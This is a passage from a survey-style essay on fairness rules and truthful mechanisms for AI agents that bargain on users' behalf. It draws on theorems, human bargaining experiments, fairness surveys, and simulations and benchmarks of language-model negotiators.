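Suppose Ana and Ben can't pay each other and must choose between X and Y, with lotteries allowed. If Ana prefers X, even slightly, she wants the highest chance of it, so she will send whichever report gives her that chance. A truthful mechanism therefore can't let the strength of her preference affect the result, which rules out the sum, the product and maximin.

Adding more options doesn't help. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved, in 1973 and 1975, that a truthful mechanism for picking one of three or more options from users' rankings must be a dictatorship, as long as every option can win and users may rank them in any order. In 1980 Aanund Hylland extended the result to numerical utilities and lotteries. If such a mechanism is truthful and always picks an option when everyone likes it best, it must draw one user at random, with odds fixed in advance,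 and pick that user's favourite. To treat Ana and Ben alike, it must toss a fair coin to decide who chooses, which can miss a compromise they would both prefer to the coin toss.

Both theorems require honesty in the strong sense and allow users to have any preferences. Dropping either condition makes more mechanisms possible. For example, Peitler describes a bargaining protocol that reaches the outcome relative utilitarianism would choose, without relying on truthful reports.

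### Discarding part of each share

When users are dividing goods, a platform can charge them in goods instead of money. Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel (2012), in *Mechanism Design for Fair Division*, use this idea to approximate the Nash product. Their Partial Allocation mechanism has three steps:

1. Find the division with the largest product of reported utilities.
2. For each user, find the division that would have the largest product if that user were absent.
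3. Give each user only a fraction of their share from step 1, and discard the rest. The fraction is the product of the other users' utilities in step 1, divided by the product of their utilities in step 2.

Suppose Ana and Ben both want as much as possible of one divisible good. The Nash product gives each of them half. Without Ana, Ben would have had all of it. Her presence halves his utility, so her share is cut by the same proportion, from a half to a quarter. The same is true of Ben. Each gets a quarter of the good, and the platform throws the other half away.

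Ana does best by reporting honestly, whatever the other users report. Her final utility is her true utility from the share in step 1, multiplied by the other users' reported utilities and divided by a number she can't influence. If she reports honestly, the platform maximises that product. Cole and colleagues show that the discarded goods correspond to Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments calculated on the logarithms of users' utilities.

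With equal weights, the mechanism guarantees each user at least half of their Nash utility when there are two users, and at least 1/e (about 37 percent) for any number of users. Cole and colleagues also proved that no truthful mechanism can guarantee everyone more than three quarters of their Nash utility when there are two users, and that this limit falls towards a half as the number of users grows.

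The mechanism does worst when all users want the same good. Splitting the good equally without asking for reports would also be truthful, and would give Ana and Ben twice as much. The mechanism does better when tastes differ. Suppose Ana values a week on a computing cluster at 3 and a week of an engineer's time at 1, and Ben has the opposite values. The Nash product gives each user their favourite. Without Ana, Ben's utility would rise from 3 to 4, so she keeps three quarters of her week on the cluster. That is worth 2.25 to her, compared with 2 for an equal split of both goods.

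The mechanism assumes that users get nothing without a deal, and that the platform knows how much utility a user loses when any part of their share is removed. The platform must also be able to cut Ana's share without affecting Ben's, which isn't possible when the same plan applies to both. Finally, users must believe that the platform will waste the goods it withholds. Once the reports are in, everyone would prefer to divide up those goods, and users who expect that to happen have a reason to lie again.

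Cole and colleagues describe a less wasteful mechanism for cases where many users want each good. It gives every user one unit of play money and raises prices until each user can spend it all on a single good they consider the best value. If every good would cost at least 10 units in a market with equal budgets, each user gets at least 10/11 of the utility they would get under the Nash product. Cole and colleagues suggest the mechanism could have suited Czechoslovakia's privatisation in the early 1990s, when citizens used vouchers to bid for shares in 1,491 firms.

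### When maximin is truthful

Maximin can remove the incentive to lie when users give only yes-or-no answers. Aziz and Brown consider a lottery that gives each user exactly one item. There are as many items as users, and each user either likes an item or doesn't. Leximin, a refinement of maximin, first finds the group with the fewest liked items per person and gives its members equal chances of getting one. It then sets aside those users and items and repeats this for everyone else. No user can gain by lying, either alone or as part of a group.

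Suppose two users like only item A, and a third likes A and B. Leximin gives each of the first two a 50 percent chance of A and gives B to the third. If one of the first two falsely claims to like B as well, all three users seem to be competing for two items, so each gets a two-thirds chance of an item they say they like. The other user who likes only A gets a two-thirds chance of A, so the liar has at most a one-third chance of the only item she wants.

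Users who divided a budget among shared projects could manipulate leximin by hiding their approval of some projects. Hiding approval doesn't help here because nobody benefits from an item that goes to somebody else. Maximising the product of users' chances of getting an item they like gives the same result as leximin, so users can't gain by lying under that rule either. The Nash rule that users could manipulate in this setting calculated its no-deal values from their reports.

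Cole and colleagues mention another case where users gain nothing by lying, in which computing jobs need resources in fixed proportions. Suppose Ana and Ben share 12 processors and 12 gigabytes of memory. Each of Ana's tasks needs one processor and two gigabytes, and each of Ben's needs two processors and one gigabyte. Either could run six tasks alone, and a rule called Dominant Resource Fairness lets each run four. If Ana claims to need three gigabytes per task, she gets enough processors for only about 2.7 tasks. The rule is a form of maximin that compares fractions of what each user could have had alone, so here it gives the same result as Kalai-Smorodinsky. Securing truthful reports this way can leave total utility low.

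### Linking many decisions

Users who face many decisions together can gain influence over one by giving up influence over another. Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein developed this idea in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (2007).

Suppose Ana and Ben disagree about 100 separate choices. Getting their way on a choice is worth either 1 or 3 to each of them, with equal odds. Tossing a coin produces an average total of 2 per choice. Favouring whoever cares more would raise this to 2.5, but if the platform asked them, both would always claim 3. Jackson and Sonnenschein's solution is to let each user claim 3 only as often as an honest user would be expected to, which here is 50 times. Ana then does best to use her claims on the choices that are worth 3 to her.

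The loss from private information shrinks toward zero as the number of linked decisions grows. This holds for any target that is efficient in users' expected utilities, so a platform can link decisions under the sum, the product or leximin, as long as it applies the rule to users' average results.

The method suits agents that settle hundreds of meeting times or delivery slots for the same people, but it would not help with a single lease. It requires the decisions to be independent of one another and the platform to know how often users really care. A user who cares about 70 of the 100 choices but can report caring about only 50 has to understate 20 of them.

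### Instructing and choosing agents

*When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (Dube, 2026) works out when users should be honest with their own agents. The most a user can gain by lying is the difference between what the agent gets for them after an honest report and the best it could get for them after any report. This difference is zero exactly when the agent is loyal, meaning it chooses the best action for its user among those that some report could lead it to take.

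Dube tested this with 25 language models that bid in an auction where the winner pays their own bid. The rival's bid was equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 300, so the best bid for a user who valued the item at 200 was 100. Most of the models bid that amount. Dube then added a safety limit that shrank large bids, turning 100 into 64. The user could restore the bid to 100 by claiming a value of 380, and users could gain by exaggerating with every model tested. A developer can avoid this by having the agent choose the best bid within the limit, instead of shrinking the bid afterwards. Users then do best by reporting their true value, although the limit may rule out some good bids.

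Users also choose which agent to send, which is itself a game. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, argue that a mediator should intervene at this stage. In one example, two users, here called Dana and Eli, each choose between an expensive model and a cheap one, and Eli can add a tool that looks up market prices. Without intervention, both choose cheap models and Eli adds the tool. If a platform bans the tool, both still choose cheap models. The last row of the table shows another outcome that would be better for both than no intervention.

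| | Dana | Eli | Sum | Product | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 3.90 | 3.90 | 7.80 | 15.21 | 3.90 |
| Price tool banned | 4.62 | 3.85 | **8.47** | **17.79** | 3.85 |
| Expensive models, no tool | 3.91 | 4.23 | 8.14 | 16.54 | **3.91** |

Madmon and Tennenholtz mostly use the utilitarian sum, which favours the ban. The Nash product also favours the ban if failing to reach a deal is worth zero, but maximin favours the expensive models. The ban leaves Eli slightly worse off than no intervention would, so it is not a safe Pareto improvement and he would have reason to reject it.

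A mediator can also promise payments that it never has to make. Suppose two users' agents need a common message format, but each user prefers a different one. The mediator promises a large bonus to any user who chooses the first format when the other user doesn't. Choosing the first format is then best for both users, so neither collects the bonus. If the mediator instead tosses a coin and recommends the same format to both users, neither has a reason to deviate, and each gets their favourite half the time.

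Madmon and Tennenholtz also used results from bargaining games between 13 older language models to calculate which models two users would send to bargain for them. Limiting the choice to one developer's models, excluding an outdated one, raised the users' total utility by about 11 percent. Recommending pairs of models and giving users vouchers for following the advice, worth about 10 percent of the original total, raised it by about 30 percent. In both cases, the mediator knows the average payoffs in advance, so the calculations don't show what would happen if users had to report them.

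### What an agent can prove

A platform doesn't need incentives for honesty about claims it can check directly. In *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, Xie (2026) distinguishes between a seller's agent proving that it followed a particular rule and proving that it received particular information.

Suppose the seller's agent promises to leave the buyer at least 20 percent of an item's value, and the buyer's agent insists on that much. The item is worth either $100 or $300, with equal odds. The seller's agent has evidence pointing to $300 that is right 78 percent of the time, so it estimates the value at $256 and asks for $205. The buyer's agent has evidence pointing to $100 that is right 72 percent of the time, so it estimates $156 and will pay at most $125. The agents don't trade, even though both follow the same rule honestly.

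Proof that the seller's agent kept to its rule would reassure a buyer who suspected it of overcharging, but it wouldn't change either agent's estimate. If the seller's agent proved what evidence it had, the buyer's agent could combine that evidence with its own, raise its estimate to about $216 and pay up to $173. That is still less than $205, so the seller's agent would also have to lower its price. Neither proof shows what the item is worth or that 20 percent is a fair share. Similarly, a platform could prove that it had applied the Nash product correctly to the utilities it received, even if those utilities were false.

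Proof can also change what users tell their agents to do. In one of Xie's numerical examples, a buyer who can't check the seller's rule demands at least 25 percent of the value, and the seller doesn't limit its agent's prices. Once the seller can prove that it limits prices, it does so, and the buyer lowers the demand to 5 percent. But sellers may provide too little proof if most of the benefit goes to buyers, who save the cost of checking, or too much if the proof mainly helps sellers justify higher prices.

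*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) considers agents that can hide a capability or a source of information but can't fake one they lack. Similarly, if a platform accepted only signed rival offers that it could confirm, Ana could hide a real offer but couldn't invent one. This check suits the Nash product with two users, because a user can gain by overstating their no-deal value but never by understating it. But no document could stop Ana from understating the value she places on plan Y, which works just as well as inventing an offer.

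## What people agree to and call fair in experiments and surveys

A platform that gets honest reports still needs a rule whose results its users will accept. Researchers have studied this in two ways. In bargaining experiments, people negotiate over money they get to keep, so the results show what they settle for when they have something at stake. In surveys, people judge how to divide something among others and gain nothing themselves. The same person might endorse one rule when judging for others and insist on a different one when bargaining.

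### Splitting a dollar

Nydegger and Owen (1974), in *Two-Person Bargaining*, tested Nash's axioms on 30 pairs of male undergraduates, who bargained face to face. Ten pairs had to divide a dollar or lose it, and all ten split it equally. Another ten did the same, except that one designated player could take no more than 60 cents. All ten again split the dollar equally, as Nash's independence axiom requires, whereas the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule would give the capped player only 37.5 cents.

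The last ten pairs divided 60 poker chips, each worth 2 cents to the first player and 1 cent to the second. A symmetric, efficient and scale-invariant rule gives each player 30 chips, worth 60 cents to the first and 30 cents to the second. Every pair instead gave the first player 20 chips and the second 40, so each earned 40 cents. If cents measure utility, this is the maximin split. Maximizing the sum would have given the first player all the chips, for a total of $1.20 instead of 80 cents. With a side payment, the first player could have taken every chip and paid the second 60 cents, leaving both better off, but the rules didn't allow side payments and nobody brought them up.

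### What each side knows

Money measures utility only for people who are neutral about risk. To avoid this assumption, Roth and Malouf (1979), in *Game-theoretic models and the role of information in bargaining*, had pairs divide 100 lottery tickets, each of which gave its holder a 1 percent chance of winning their own prize. Because each player either won their prize or got nothing, their expected utility was proportional to their chance of winning, whatever their attitude to risk. Any scale-invariant rule that uses only utilities must therefore ignore the size of the prizes.

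In one game, the prizes were $1.25 and $3.75. The Nash product gives each player 50 tickets, while equal expected winnings would require 75 for the player with the smaller prize and 25 for the other. When players knew only their own prize, they split the tickets almost equally. When both knew both prizes, the player with the smaller prize got 34.6 more tickets than the other on average, more than two thirds of the 50-ticket gap needed to equalize expected winnings. The utilities were the same in both versions, so a theory based only on utilities can't explain the difference.

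Players who knew only their own prize may have split nearly equally because they divided whatever both could see, rather than because they favoured the Nash product. *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Malouf, 1982) tested this with chips. In some games, the first player had to give up two chips for every chip the second received, and a scale-invariant rule would have given the first player 75 chips and the second 37.5. Players who knew only what their own chips were worth stayed close to equal numbers, with average gaps of 2 to 7 chips. When both knew that a chip paid one of them 1 cent and the other 3 cents, nearly all efficient deals fell between equal chips and equal money.

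The information a platform shows its users may therefore affect which deals they demand. If Ana and Ben can see each other's gains in dollars, they will probably favor plan Y, which gives each $2. If they see only the probabilities of the two plans, they may see a fair coin flip as the obvious compromise.

Even in these experiments, most people were willing to let the other player gain more when they lost nothing by it, as leximin recommends. In another game, one player could have up to 60 lottery tickets and the other up to 30, and neither player's tickets reduced the other's. Of 19 pairs, 17 took the full 60 and 30, and only one stopped at 30 each.

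### Which axioms people violate

Navarro and Veszteg (2020), in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, ran a broader test with 102 people in Paris and 108 in Tokyo. Participants played owners of virtual chicken farms and earned real money from the eggs. Each pair had five minutes to divide 150 hens and could chat and exchange offers freely. The 12 versions of the task varied how many eggs each hen laid, how much tax the owners paid, and how many hens each would get without a deal. Pairs reached a deal 86 percent of the time, and 99 percent of those deals divided all the hens.

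In one version, one farm's hens laid twice as many eggs as the other's, and each owner would get 30 hens without a deal. The Nash product gives each owner 75 hens. The most common deal instead equalised the owners' total earnings at 100 units each, by giving 50 hens to the more productive farm and 100 to the other. This violates scale invariance. It also differs from maximin applied to gains over no deal. Without a deal, the owner with the better hens would have earned 60 units and the other 30, so equal gains would have left them with 120 and 90.

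Some even accepted less than they would have had without a deal. In a version where one owner would get 180 units without a deal and the other 30, fewer than half of the deals left both owners at least as well off as having no deal. The bargaining rules in the earlier theorems all assume that this can't happen. People would only sacrifice so much for equality, though. Equal splits made up 32 percent of deals when they gave the favoured owner 17 percent less than the no-deal payoff, and about 19 percent when they gave that owner 44 percent less. When the reduction was 62 percent, nobody agreed to an equal split.

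The results fit two other axioms better. Taxes that affected only outcomes people weren't choosing anyway made no clear difference to earnings, which supports the independence axiom. Taxes that ruled out the usual deal lowered the taxed owner's earnings, which supports the monotonicity axiom.

Navarro and Veszteg compared the deals with several rules. One rule, deal-me-out, splits the money equally unless one person would do better without a deal. That person then gets exactly their no-deal payoff, and the other gets the rest.

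| Rule | Deals that match it exactly | Average distance from actual deals |
|---|---|---|
| Equal money | 45.5% | 20.6 |
| Deal-me-out | 43.0% | 11.7 |
| Nash product | 27.7% | 17.3 |
| Maximin (equal gains) | 24.4% | 15.2 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 12.7% | 17.3 |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because the rules sometimes pick the same deal. Equal money does well on exact matches but badly on average distance, because pairs that rejected it often ended up far from it. When Navarro and Veszteg replaced the hens with tokens and repeated the experiment with 42 new people in each city, they got much the same results.

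Anbarci and Feltovich (2013), in *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, also found that people pay too little attention to what happens without a deal. Their participants responded only about half as much as theory predicts to changes in either side's disagreement payoff. Suppose two people are dividing $100, and one gets an outside offer of $40. If each person's utility rises in proportion to money, the Nash product and maximin both raise that person's share from $50 to $70. Half the predicted response would raise it to only $60. Anbarci and Feltovich showed that risk aversion can't explain this, but a simple model in which people care about each other's payoffs can.

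A platform that applied the Nash product would take full account of outside offers, so a user with a good one would probably get more than they could have won in person, and a user who invented one would gain more from the lie. The other side might also reject the resulting deal. When pairs in Paris and Tokyo failed to agree, the usual reason was that the owner with the worse no-deal payoff refused to earn less than the other, even if the proposed deal was better for them than no deal.

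### How a rule becomes customary

People who play the same game many times may become used to a particular division. Binmore, Swierzbinski and colleagues studied whether such habits last in *Focal Points and Bargaining* (1993). Students at the University of Michigan, in groups of 12, played Nash's game of simultaneous demands for lottery tickets, with slight uncertainty about which pairs of demands could both be met. They first played ten practice rounds against computer opponents whose demands gradually approached the division picked by one of four rules. They then played 40 rounds against each other with changing partners, taking each role in about half the rounds.

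| Rule used in practice | First player's tickets | Second player's tickets | Average | Distance from the rule after 40 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 2.64 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 6.8 | 3.4 | 5.1 | 0.84 |
| Nash product | 8.4 | 2.9 | 5.65 | 0.13 |
| Sum | 9.9 | 2.1 | 6.0 | 1.55 |

Practice was enough to start the groups close to any of the four divisions, although the sum was the hardest to establish. Groups that had practised with maximin then drifted to about 6.7 and 3.5 tickets, and those that had practised with the sum also moved away from it. By the end, the typical player's demand in every group was within a fraction of a ticket of the best reply to the other side's typical demand.

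The sum failed even though everybody played both roles and would have earned most under it over many rounds. Harsanyi's argument for the sum is strongest in this situation. But a second player with only 2.1 tickets can ask for slightly more at little risk, and once enough people do so, players stop keeping to the sum. With this kind of uncertainty, the game's equilibria lie near the Nash point, so the success of the Nash product isn't evidence that people liked it. A platform that wanted users to keep to the sum would have to enforce it.

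After the last round, Binmore and colleagues asked all 252 players, including some groups that had played with a simpler display, what division would be fair. Groups tended to name the division they had ended up with. Groups whose typical final demand for the first player was one ticket higher also named a fair share for that player that was one ticket higher, on average. The link was much weaker for individuals. Only 35 percent of players said that people ought to "play fair" in this game instead of using whatever bargaining power they had.

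This makes users' approval weaker evidence that a rule is fair. If people come to see their usual result as fair, a platform could introduce almost any rule that users will stick to and later find that they endorse it.

### Bargaining for somebody else

In all these experiments, people bargained for themselves. In *Bargaining Through Agents*, Schotter, Zheng and Snyder (2000) observe that face-to-face bargaining is extremely efficient in the laboratory but often breaks down in the real world. They attribute the difference to the fact that real-world bargainers usually represent somebody else. If they are right, the 86 percent agreement rate in Paris and Tokyo may overstate how often agents, human or artificial, would reach agreement.

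Having an agent negotiate could also change which deals people reach. Someone bargaining in person who gives up 80 units for the sake of equality is giving up their own money. An agent told to get as much as possible for its user would rightly refuse that deal, unless the user had said that equality mattered. A platform therefore can't assume that agents will reproduce the equal splits their users would have chosen in person.

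### What observers endorse

Moore and colleagues asked observers in the United States to choose the "best compromise" among three health proposals that affected three groups of equal size. The proposals cut waiting times, travel times or the cost of a visit, or added years of life. For their main test, they used only the amounts 1, 51 and 101, and selected cases where one proposal had the highest sum and another had the highest Nash product.

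The survey had four versions, each with 102 participants. One showed only the numbers. Another added a chart in which the option with the highest sum covered the largest area, a third added a chart in which the option with the highest product filled the largest volume, and the last included both charts. Each version produced 216 answers in the cases where the rules disagreed.

| What participants saw | Chose the product's proposal | Chose the sum's proposal | Chose neither |
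|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 116 | 37 | 63 |
| Area chart | 165 | 26 | 25 |
| Volume chart | 145 | 38 | 33 |
| Both charts | 158 | 24 | 34 |

The product won by a wide margin even with the area chart, which should have helped the sum. The answers from participants who saw only numbers are less reliable. When both rules favoured the same proposal, these participants picked it in only 56 of 132 answers, not far above the 44 expected from guessing. Participants who saw charts picked it in between 85 and 100 answers.

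These results are strong evidence against the plain sum but weaker evidence for the product. With only these three amounts, the sum and the product can strictly disagree only over a choice between 51 for every group and 101 for two groups with 1 for the third. The product favours the equal proposal, but so does maximin, and so would anyone who simply likes equal shares.

Moore and colleagues also ran a test with amounts drawn at random from 1 to 101 and no charts, and participants again favoured the product over the sum. Participants also strongly preferred the product to maximin. This agrees with an experiment by Bruner, which Moore and colleagues cite, in which people preferred the largest total to the best result for the worst off.

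They also tested a version of the sum that subtracts a penalty for the average gap between groups. Participants preferred the product's choice whenever the two rules disagreed, but this is limited evidence for the product. At two of the penalty levels the rules never disagreed, so the survey couldn't separate them. At the highest level the formula ignores the total and treats 1 for everybody as no worse than 101 for everybody, so it is no surprise that people rejected it.

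The product's advantage might also depend on the survey's zero point. If every amount were 100 higher, the product, unlike maximin, would favour the unequal proposal. Asking people about those larger amounts would show whether they follow the product or just dislike leaving one group behind.

The older language model GPT-4 also favoured the product when the rules disagreed. But in the cases built from 1, 51 and 101 where the rules agreed, it did better than chance only when the prompt described the steps for calculating the product, so its apparent preference for the product is hard to interpret.

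How often the choice of rule matters depends on the options available. The sum and the product disagreed in 17 percent of the randomly generated cases, but much less often in three existing datasets: 1,521 of 98,694 moral dilemmas in Value Kaleidoscope, 3 of 291 cases in NLPositionality, and 89 of 12,600 in Moral Machine, which concerns self-driving cars. The dataset figures are rough because Moore and colleagues had to convert each dataset into numbers that the rules could use. The two rules may well disagree more often in negotiations, which offer many ways to trade one side's gain against the other's.

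### A high average with a floor

In experiments from the 1980s onwards, the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer had small groups of students agree on a principle for distributing income before any of them knew what income they would get. They then paid the students according to that principle. Most groups chose to maximize average income subject to a guaranteed minimum, and hardly any chose maximin.

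This result partly supports both Harsanyi and Rawls. Behind something like a veil of ignorance, people wanted protection against the worst outcomes, but there was a limit to what they would give up for it. The result also fits Moore and colleagues' main survey findings, since any floor above 1 and up to 51 would rule out the unequal proposal.

For Ana and Ben, a floor shifts the disagreement to how high the floor should be. If each must expect a gain of at least 1, plan X gives the highest total. A floor of 1.5 leads to the fair coin, and a floor of 2 leads to plan Y. A platform would have to choose the floor, and a floor on gains means little unless the gains are measured in the same unit. It is easier to set a floor in dollars, or as the worst wage or delivery time that any user should have to accept.

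### Utilities or money

The bargaining experiments show that people want to compare payoffs when they can see them in a common unit. This seems to count heavily against scale invariance, which gives the Nash product much of its appeal. But the participants were comparing dollars, euros or chips, and nobody had to judge whether a euro meant more to one person than to the other, so the results don't help us compare a tenant's wish for a quiet street with a landlord's wish for a long lease.

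The surveys have a similar gap, because Moore and colleagues treated the savings, minutes and years they showed participants as utilities. If a participant thinks the value of a saving rises with its square root, the equal proposal has a total value of about 21.4 and the unequal one about 21.1, so a utilitarian would also choose the equal proposal. If the participant thinks value rises with the logarithm of a saving, the sum of the values always ranks proposals in the same order as the product of the savings.

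This explanation is plausible for years of life, since the first extra year may matter more than the hundredth. It is less convincing for the price of a doctor's visit, because few people would value the second $50 much less than the first. Some participants probably objected to the inequality itself. To find out how many, researchers would have to ask each participant how much the amounts were worth to the groups and check which rule fits the answers.

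The distinction matters for a platform that receives utilities from agents. If those utilities already reflect diminishing returns, applying the product because people liked it for dollars could count the same concern twice. Suppose two users with square-root utility for money can either get $36 each or get $100 and $9. In dollars, the product favours the equal split by 1,296 to 900, and the sum favours the unequal one by 109 to 72. In utilities, the product still favours the equal split, and the sum still favours the unequal one, by 13 to 12. Someone who endorsed the equal split only because extra dollars are worth less to people who already have many would have to accept the unequal split here, as the utilitarian sum implies.

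Unpopularity is a stronger reason to reject a rule than popularity is to adopt one. A designer should expect people to refuse deals that leave one side with almost nothing, even when theorems support those deals. But the majority who favoured the Nash product were US observers with nothing at stake, and bargainers in Paris and Tokyo reached deals that matched an equal split of the money much more often than the Nash product. A platform could get more relevant evidence by explaining the rules to its own users and letting them choose before they know which side of a negotiation they will be on.

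## Simulations and trials with AI negotiators

When AI agents from different developers disagree about what is fair, they may have no way to notice the disagreement and talk about it, as two people could. Stastny and colleagues simulated this problem in 2021 with small learning programs, before language models were negotiating for anyone.

### When agents hold different rules

Stastny and colleagues trained their programs with two methods. In the first, approximate Markov tit-for-tat, the developer picks a measure of joint welfare and the program learns to maximise it. The program also learns a punishment to use if the other player stops cooperating. The second, LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness), needs no welfare measure. Each program adjusts its behaviour while predicting how the other will learn in response.

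The programs played two bargaining games. One was the two-plan example, repeated many times. In the other, a red and a blue player move around a grid where coins appear. Both must step on a "cooperation coin" together to collect it, and it is worth more to one player than to the other. Each player can also collect "disagreement coins" of their own colour without the other's help. Always taking the cooperation coins gives the largest total, but under a rule that favours equality, the disadvantaged player can occasionally take a disagreement coin.

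Some of the tit-for-tat programs maximised the sum. Others maximised the sum minus a penalty for the gap between the players' recent rewards, which, like maximin, favours more equal outcomes. Stastny and colleagues scored each pair of programs by whichever measure gave the higher score, so a pair could get the top score by doing what either rule recommends. The table gives the scores in the coin game for programs trained separately.

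| One player's rule | Other player: sum | Other player: inequality penalty | Other player: accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.82 | **0.12** | 0.69 |
| Inequality penalty | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Accepts either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

When the two players used different rules, the score was 0.12 with one assignment of rules and 0.92 when the rules were swapped. The assignment matters because the players have different roles in this game. The low score probably arose because the disadvantaged player took disagreement coins to make the outcome more equal, and the other player's program mistook this for cheating. Stastny and colleagues observed such mistaken punishments. With the rules swapped, the disadvantaged player doesn't ask for anything extra, so the other player has no reason to punish it.

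In the repeated two-plan game, nobody had given the LOLA programs a rule, but some training runs settled on X and others on Y, and programs from different runs then failed to coordinate. Developers can therefore create this problem without thinking about fairness. In the coin game, nearly all LOLA runs ended close to the equal outcome, so mixing programs from different runs did little extra damage.

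The tit-for-tat clashes were somewhat cleaner than real ones would be. In the two-plan game, Stastny and colleagues discarded the programs that were trained to maximise the sum but learned to play Y instead. A real developer might not notice such a failure.

### The price of flexibility

To reduce these clashes, Stastny and colleagues gave some tit-for-tat programs a list of acceptable rules instead of one. If the other player seems to be following a different rule, the program draws a new rule at random from its list. It punishes only when the other player's behaviour looks like real cheating. Making one of the two programs flexible raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which program was flexible. The programs still failed to coordinate when their lists had no rule in common.

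Suppose Ana's agent accepts either plan and picks at random each round until the agents match, while Ben's always insists on Y. They lose one round on average and then settle on Y. The pair loses very little this way, but Ana gets only 2 in every later round. If both agents had been flexible, they would have been equally likely to settle on X or Y, so Ana would have expected 3 and Ben 1.5. Ben gains by sending a stubborn agent, and Ana would too if Ben's agent were flexible. If both send stubborn agents, they get nothing.

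Stastny and colleagues prove that some version of this trade-off is unavoidable. Suppose Ana's agent belongs to an equilibrium that leads to X, and Ben's to one that leads to Y. When the two meet, Ana can't get more than 2. If she did, her agent would be a better reply to Ben's than the agent that leads to Y, so Y wouldn't be an equilibrium outcome. By the same argument, Ben can't get more than 1. An agent that does better than this against partners with many different rules has to give way to some of them, and a partner who knows this can profit by refusing to give way.

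### Language models in similar games

Stastny and colleagues suggested that future agents might discuss which rule to use, and language models can at least hold such a discussion. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026) had two models debate how to divide three intensive-care beds, two ventilators, and limited medicine, nursing time and surgery among eight hospital patients. One model could consult texts supporting an ethical framework, such as utilitarianism or Rawls's theory. The other either had no such guidance or was given prompts or documents that favoured certain demographic groups over medical need. After three rounds, each model submitted its final allocation.

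The model with the ethical framework partly restored access for patients whom the biased model had neglected, but did not fully persuade the biased model. Models also did not consistently follow their assigned frameworks, so a user who tells an agent to maximise the smallest gain can't assume that it will. The experiment never paired a utilitarian model with a Rawlsian one, so it doesn't show what happens when language models follow different rules. It also did not include a no-deal outcome that would penalise a model for refusing to compromise.

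*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of two-player games, comes closer to the conflict between X and Y. It tested 15 models on 1,535 scenarios about AI risks. In 141 of them, both players gain by choosing the same option but each prefers a different one. Two copies of the same model, unable to communicate, chose the same option only 47 percent of the time, about as often as if they had tossed coins. The rate ranged from 23 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 68 percent for Claude 4.5 Opus, both since superseded. These scenarios are symmetric between the players, so the sum, the product and maximin all rank the two options equally, and agents that share a rule would still need a way to break the tie.

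A mediator can give each player a private recommendation that fits the other's. Across all the scenarios, adding a mediator raised the share of choices that produced the largest total by 31 percentage points, averaged over six models.

Letting the models talk or sign contracts was less reliable. In Chicken, each player gains by holding firm if the other gives way, but holding firm is disastrous for both if neither does. Both models held firm 6 percent of the time without intervention, 26 percent when they exchanged messages and 38 percent when they had contracts. The rate rose because a model that predicted the other side would give way often held firm. An agent that announces its flexibility may likewise lead the other side to hold firm.

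Cobben and colleagues also found that models played more selfishly when the prompt included numerical payoffs. In Chicken and the prisoner's dilemma, the share of choices that maximised the total payoff was 10.6 percentage points lower on average with the numbers than without them, although several models hardly changed. A platform whose agents compare utilities may therefore get tougher bargaining than one whose agents describe their users' interests in words.

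### The rules as yardsticks

Most benchmarks use the three rules to score completed negotiations. In Liu and colleagues' buying and selling tasks, the same model played both sides, and each side's score was its gain as a share of the largest possible joint gain. The table gives averages over all 160 tasks. The last column is the sum minus the smaller share.

| Model | Product (at most 0.25) | Sum (at most 1) | Smaller share (at most 0.5) | Larger share |
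|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.075 | 0.54 | 0.148 | 0.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.064 | 0.43 | 0.126 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.060 | 0.41 | 0.119 | 0.29 |
| InternVL3-38B | 0.044 | 0.29 | 0.085 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 0.043 | 0.35 | 0.083 | 0.27 |

The three rules rank the models almost identically, and every model scores far below the maximum on each. GPT-5.4 overtakes Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the benchmark's main score, which also rewards completing deals quickly. Claude ran out of time in 7.5 percent of tasks and GPT-5.4 in 3.1 percent.

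Running out of time explains little of the weakest results. InternVL3-38B's agents ran out of time in only 8.2 percent of tasks, but their average total was 0.29, compared with 0.57 for the contracts they agreed on. Most of this gap presumably comes from contracts that left one side worse off than no deal, which Liu and colleagues scored as zero. The bargaining rules assume that users would refuse such contracts, but a platform can't rely on users' agents to refuse them.

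The rules agree so closely here because the price works as a side payment, so all three favour the contract with the largest total. Agents that overlook a valuable trade-off, such as a longer lease for a lower rent, therefore lose points under all three.

Averaging the product over tasks can also reward erratic negotiators. Suppose one pair of agents captures the full joint gain in half its tasks and nothing in the rest, while another pair captures 60 percent every time. Both pairs split their gains equally. If the full joint gain counts as 1, the erratic pair has the higher average product (0.125 versus 0.09) but the lower average total (0.5 versus 0.6). For users who negotiate often, it makes more sense to average each side's gains before multiplying, which gives 0.0625 for the erratic pair and 0.09 for the steady one.

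Cobben and colleagues found that the sum, the product and maximin pick the same outcomes in 90 percent of their scenarios. All the exceptions are in Chicken, where the rules differ in roughly 40 percent of scenarios. The high agreement is again largely due to the choice of games, which are all symmetric. If both players can get the same high payoff by cooperating, every rule usually picks that outcome. The two-plan example is asymmetric, as are most negotiations between a tenant and a landlord, so we can't infer much from the 90 percent figure about how often the choice of rule would matter there.

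Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, re-examined a benchmark in which six parties negotiate over five issues, with 720 possible deals. Each party scores a deal from 0 to 100 and has a minimum acceptable score. A deal passes if it meets the minimums of at least five parties, including two that hold vetoes. The original benchmark tracked the total score. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues added the smallest score and the product, and found that both largely followed the total as the talks went on. They took this as a sign that no single party was dominating.

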